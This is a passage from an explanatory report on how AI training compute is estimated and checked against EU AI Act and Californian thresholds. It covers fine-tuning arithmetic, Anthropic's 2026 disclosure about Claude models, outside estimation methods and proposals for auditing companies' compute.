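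Suppose that the service processed 2 billion tokens, including repeated passes over the same examples. The firm doesn't know the model's size, so it assumes a trillion active parameters. That is about two and a half times as many as Llama 3.1 405B uses and more than 18 times as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra. The compute is then

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

The firm's estimate is 36% of the lowest fallback limit, 3.3 × 10²². For models with systemic risk, which include many leading closed models, the fallback limit is 3.3 × 10²⁴, almost 280 times the estimate. At the assumed model size, the firm would have to train on 5.6 billion tokens to reach the lower limit and about 560 billion to reach the higher one.

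The firm can also compare token counts directly, without relying on the assumed trillion parameters, because the model's size cancels out. Its 2 billion tokens are more than a third of the original's only if the original model was trained on fewer than 6 billion. Every language model for which the Commission gives a token count was trained on at least 3.3 trillion.

The estimate could be somewhat too low and still fall under even the lowest limit. If the service trained only an adapter, the factor is closer to four than six and the estimate falls to about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. With reinforcement learning at 10 FLOP per parameter per token, it rises to 2.0 × 10²². The 2 billion tokens must then include every token the model generated, which can be many times the number the firm uploaded. Very long texts also add attention compute. Reinforcement learning and long texts together could raise the estimate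 to the lowest limit.

The fine-tuning bill provides a separate check on the compute estimate. Suppose the firm paid 20,000 dollars, at 10 dollars per million tokens, and the service could rent H100s for two dollars an hour. If the service did not sell at a loss, it used at most 10,000 chip hours. That would be 3.6 × 10²² FLOP at the full 16-bit peak, slightly over the lowest limit, or 1.8 × 10²² at a more realistic 50% of peak. This bound is weaker than the one from the token count, because a developer may subsidise fine-tuning to attract customers or use cheaper chips of its own.

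### What the original provider has to disclose

The AI Act gives companies that modify a model less information than they need. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. A firm that fine-tunes a model for its own chatbot qualifies for this documentation, but one that only modifies a model and passes on the weights may not.

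Annex XII of the Act lists what this documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, its number of parameters and information about the training data, such as its type and origin. Training compute is not on that list. It is in Annex XI, a longer list of information that the AI Office and national authorities can request from the provider. A modifier that also builds an AI system is therefore entitled to ask for the number of parameters, but has to rely on the provider's goodwill for the training compute. For a mixture-of-experts model, the number of parameters may not be enough, because Annex XII does not specifically require the number of active parameters.

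Providers of open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to SemiAnalysis. If Alibaba meets the other conditions, it does not have to give Thomson Reuters any documentation. An open model's page usually gives every layer size but may leave out the number of training tokens, which is the number a modifier most needs. The European Commission's reason for the exemption, that open models are already transparent, therefore does not always hold for that number.

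Open-source providers must still publish a summary of their training content, so a modifier should check it for any indication of how much data was used. If a provider withholds documentation it is required to provide, the companies that build on its model can complain to the AI Office.

### Estimating without full information

A modifier can usually settle the question without knowing the original's exact compute. It needs a maximum for its own modification and a minimum for the original. If the maximum is less than a third of the minimum, better figures would not change the answer. The following steps are in order of effort:

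- Check whether the original has systemic risk, since this changes the fallback limit by a factor of 100. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of such models.
- Ask the original provider for its training compute or token count. A provider that wants to keep both secret can still confirm that a modification is under a third, which reveals very little about the model.
- Ask the hosted service how many tokens it processed, including repeated passes and generated answers, and whether it trained the whole model or an adapter.
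- If the modifier rented chips, take the chip hours from the bill and multiply them by the peak speed. This gives a maximum that doesn't depend on utilisation. At 16-bit precision, it takes about 9,400 H100 hours or 4,100 B200 hours to reach 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a firm that rented fewer can't have exceeded even the lowest limit. For 8-bit work, the number of hours is half as large.
- Calculate the operations from the number of tokens as well, and look for the cause if the two methods disagree. In Thomson's case, this would have exposed the 85%.
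- Write down each figure or assumption, where it came from and the date. A modifier that decides it is not a provider may have to explain why.

For the firm with the hosted model, the record could be as short as this:

| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 2 billion | 2 billion | The service's bill |
| Active parameters | 20 billion | 1 trillion | Published models; assumption |
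| FLOP per parameter per token | 4 | 10 | Adapter; reinforcement learning |
| Total FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²² | |

The high figure is 125 times the low one. That range is far too wide for a provider to report as its training compute, but it is good enough for this firm because both figures are under every limit.

When the range includes a limit, the modifier has to find better information or accept the duties. If the original model has no systemic risk, accepting them may be less work than arguing, since the modifier has to describe only the training and data it added. If the original does have systemic risk, the duties are heavy, but 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about a million B200 hours at 40% utilisation, and a company that can pay for those can also afford to record how many tokens it trained on.

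## The Claude models of 2026: estimating a closed model from outside

Thomson Reuters knew almost everything about the model it built on except the number of training tokens. Outsiders know much less about the closed Claude models, because Anthropic does not publish their parameter counts, the number of training tokens, or how many chips it trained them on and for how long. Anyone estimating their training compute therefore has to guess. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that outsiders had generally guessed too high and that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

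### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish made the statement on the social network X. The same day, Anthropic published a longer post by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 paper is the usual reference for the 6ND formula. Kaplan released the company's pretraining losses in the post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and discussed whether AI companies should use such losses to limit how fast they advance.

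According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Kaplan also wrote that algorithms have improved so much that a model's total training compute is now a far worse guide to its abilities than its pretraining loss. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any one run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

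The 10²⁶ figure apparently includes reinforcement learning, although that last remark suggests otherwise. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported that McCandlish had clarified on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. It is unclear whether it also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

The reports of the disclosure contain no figure for any single model, no list of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP and no description of how Anthropic did the calculation. The method could matter a good deal if Anthropic made one model by continuing to train another. Suppose that it trained a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then trained the same weights with another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to make its successor. The second run alone is well below 10²⁶ FLOP, but California's law also counts the original run, so the total of 1.1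 × 10²⁶ FLOP is over its threshold.

McCandlish used the figure to argue for lower legal thresholds. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some highly capable models, and that the 10²⁵ threshold Anthropic now recommends might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to argue for a lower threshold, so it seems unlikely that Anthropic deliberately understated the figure. It could still have counted less of the compute than a regulator would.

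EconoTimes' figure of roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for the leading models is at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. For Claude models only somewhat below 10²⁶ FLOP, whether California's law applies can depend on how the compute is counted.

### Parameters from price and speed

The price of a service gives a rough idea of how many parameters the model uses per token, because reading a token takes 2N FLOP and the developer has to pay for the chips. Suppose that a service charges five dollars per million input tokens, that 60% of this is margin, and that an H100 costs two dollars an hour. The remaining two dollars pay for one chip hour per million tokens. At 40% utilisation, the calculation is

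- 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 40% = 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- ÷ 1 million tokens = 1.42 × 10¹² FLOP per token
- ÷ 2 = 7.1 × 10¹¹ active parameters

At 20% utilisation, the same price would imply only half as many parameters. An outsider can observe neither the utilisation nor the margin.

The speed at which a model generates text puts an upper limit on its number of active weights, because the chips have to read all of those weights from memory to generate each token. Eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes per second, so if they generate 60 tokens per second for a user, the model can have at most 450 billion active weights of 8 bits each. But an outsider has to guess the number of chips, and the limit no longer holds if the service drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together, since the chips then read the weights once for several tokens.

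The outsider still needs the number of training tokens. A common assumption is that the developer chose the number that gives the best model for its compute, and that this is a fixed multiple r of the active parameters. Training compute is then

C = 6 × N × rN = 6rN²

so a guess for N that is twice too high makes the compute four times too high.

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov revised an estimate of this kind for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. The first four rows of the table are his figures, and the rest follow from them. The training time assumes 40% utilisation.

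| | Earlier guess | Guess after the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Chips, as H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 6ND | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training time | 89 days | 85 days |

Nesov thinks several of the Opus 4 models of 2026 are likely to be among those below 10²⁶. If they are, his earlier guess was more than three times too high. The true error is probably larger, because he was estimating only the initial training and Anthropic's limit includes reinforcement learning, but we can't tell how much larger from an upper limit. The disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10²⁶.

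The new guess agrees with the disclosure because Nesov changed several assumptions at once to make it fit. Other combinations would fit this single fact too. For example, 650 billion parameters and 25 training tokens per parameter would give 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The disclosure was about released models, but it also led him to lower his forecast for Anthropic's next large pretraining run by a factor of four, from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

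### Chips, duration and money

Hardware-based estimates are easier when the developer has published at least the chip time. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of work on V100 chips. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, which gives

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 30% = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

For GPT-4, it had to rely on second-hand reports to estimate the chips and the duration.

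Spending is a poor substitute for such details. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly ten billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost 140 million dollars at two dollars an hour, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. An outsider who assumed that one run used a tenth of that spending would estimate 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

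Estimates based on the size of a company's data centres have the same weakness. They depend on the share of the chips used to train one model. A company that needs most of its chips to serve customers and run experiments can have enormous data centres but fairly small training runs.

### Compute from benchmark scores

When a developer reveals almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from test scores. It collects models with known compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve to their scores. In its simplest form the curve is

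s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

where s is the share of correct answers and the fit determines a and b. Solving for C gives the compute that a comparison model would have needed to reach the new model's score:

log₁₀ C = (ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) − a) ÷ b

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks and tests the fit by holding back some scores. It also uses what it knows about the developer's hardware.

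The method works best in the middle of the curve. Suppose that ten times as much compute raises the score on a benchmark from 48% to 77%. Going from 49% to 51% then requires 15% more compute, while going from 94% to 96% requires more than doubling it. A benchmark that the leading models have nearly solved therefore gives only a rough estimate.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the developer gets as much ability out of each FLOP as the developers of the comparison models. If it gets m times as much, its model scores like a comparison model with m times the compute, and the estimate is m times too high. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied about 100 public models and found large differences in training efficiency between model families. Anthropic believes that its training is more efficient than its competitors', though McCandlish acknowledged that it doesn't know their figures.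 If Anthropic is right, benchmark-based estimates of Claude models will be too high.

For leading models of 2024, Epoch AI tried to limit this error by using only comparison models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. That helps if the new model is no more efficient than the comparison group. Nesov guesses that improvements Anthropic adopted in 2026 have the same effect as about tripling the compute. If that is right, a curve fitted to models without them would give 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model that took 10²⁶. Testing the curve on held-out benchmark scores would not reveal the mistake, because a more efficient model would probably do better on most of the benchmarks.

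Reinforcement learning can produce even larger errors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably made its reasoning model o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% additional compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while o1, thinking for longer at its highest setting, scored 77%. On the curve above, that gain would look like ten times the compute.

Claude models show a similar pattern. 机器之心 lists the same pretraining loss, 0.279, for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of many benchmarks rose from 130 to 140.5. Estimating compute from the losses instead of the scores would avoid this problem, but better data or algorithms can also lower the loss, so an outsider would still have to guess the developer's efficiency.

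Benchmark-based estimates also can't serve as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores, because making them requires assuming that it does. Epoch AI recommends leaving them out of studies of that relationship.

### Multiplying four guesses

A hardware-based estimate multiplies four factors, and an outsider may have to guess all of them. The table gives a best guess for each factor in an imaginary run. The last column shows how far off each guess could be in either direction, with 90% confidence.

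| Factor | Best guess | Could be off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 25,000 | 2 |
| Training time | 90 days | 1.5 |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.4 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 1.4 |

The peak speed is the geometric mean of the H100's 16-bit and 8-bit peaks, because an outsider doesn't know which format the developer used. Multiplying the best guesses gives 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

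If all four guesses were too low by the full amount, the true figure would be 2 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 5.9 times as high. That is unlikely, since some errors will usually offset others. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If f₁ to f₄ are the factors in the last column, the combined factor F follows from

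ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²)

The squares are 0.48, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.11. They add up to 0.87, whose square root is 0.93, so F is about 2.5. The 90% range is 3.7 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The best estimate is below California's threshold, but on these assumptions the model has about a 47% chance of being above it.

The formula also shows which information is worth looking for. Knowing the exact number of chips would reduce F from 2.5 to 1.9, but knowing the exact utilisation would reduce it only to 2.4.

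The errors may not be independent. If the outsider took both the number of chips and the duration from a competitor's run, both may be too high for the same reason. In the extreme case, their factors multiply to 3 before the formula combines them with the others, and F rises to 3.3.

Errors in the estimates of peak speed and utilisation tend to go in opposite directions, because a run in 8-bit numbers usually reaches a smaller share of the chip's 8-bit peak. Guessing the useful speed per chip directly is therefore often better. The table implies 490 trillion FLOP/s per chip, but Meta got about 400 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek got 385 trillion for DeepSeek-V3, so the best guess is probably about 20% too high.

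Epoch AI uses much wider ranges for estimates based on so little information. It labels an estimate "Confident" if it is 90% sure that the true figure is within a factor of three, "Likely" for a factor of ten and "Speculative" for a factor of 31. Estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time are usually labeled "Speculative". The formula would give a factor of 31 only if each of the four guesses were uncertain by a factor of 5.6.

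The wider range still makes sense because the formula covers only errors in the four numbers, not the possibility that the developer built the model on an older one or that a press report described a different run. Nesov's earlier guess for Opus 4 was reasonable by this standard. But a factor of 31 in either direction around 10²⁶ gives a range of 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is too wide to establish whether a model is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold or California's.

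### Checking a reported figure

Regulators who have only the developer's figure are not much better placed than other outsiders. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

An auditor with access to the developer's records could compare an operation count with the chip hours. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 28 million chip hours. If a model took fewer H100 hours than that in total, and the developer used 16-bit numbers, the model must be below 10²⁶ FLOP. If it took 100 million hours, it would be below 10²⁶ at 25% utilisation and above it at 30%, so the auditor would also need the number of active parameters and tokens.

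Close agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but it can't rule out small errors, since the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in the JRC's comparison of 23 models. The estimates will also still agree if a company leaves the same stage, such as generating synthetic data, out of both.

Cloud companies could supply figures for chip hours that don't come from the developer. They already record the type and number of chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as feasible today. Its main weakness is that each provider sees only its own chips, while a developer may use several providers or its own data centres. Billing records also don't show which model the chips were training.

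Patterns of power use and network traffic can help software distinguish training from other work. Ansari cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work. The classifier also would not show which of many training runs belonged to a particular model.

Counting operations on the chips seems more direct. H100s already have counters for this, but they were designed for debugging, and a developer could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years before enough of them are in use. Even a perfect counter would include recomputation and padding, so its total would need correcting before it could be compared with a legal threshold.

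Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies account for all their compute instead. A company would log the chip hours, the chip type and who ran the job for every job on its chips. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100 hours, and sort the jobs by type of work. About every two weeks, it would publish each type's share of the total, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In their example, 64% of the compute goes to research and development that makes AI more capable, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle.

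The purpose is to let a company prove that it has slowed its AI development, so the published shares would not reveal any single model's training compute. The underlying log would be more useful for estimating it. When a model generates text inside the company, including rollouts for reinforcement learning, the log would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. An auditor who knew the number of active parameters, N, could calculate the generation compute as 2N per token. For training jobs, the log would include the code, the datasets and links to any jobs they started, so the auditor could trace the stages that led to a finished model.

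The auditor would still need the number of tokens or a separate utilisation for each type of job to convert chip hours into FLOP, because utilisation was much lower in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning than in V3's pre-training.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's work into two parts: checking that the visible chips did what the company claims, and that the company has no hidden chips. Better logs help only with the visible chips. To look for hidden ones, the auditor needs outside evidence such as chip purchases, power use and cloud bills.

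Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail. A 6% error would be small for a company's overall accounts but large for a single model. If the 6% refers to all the company's compute, then for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 the error would be worth about $600 million, enough for four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.
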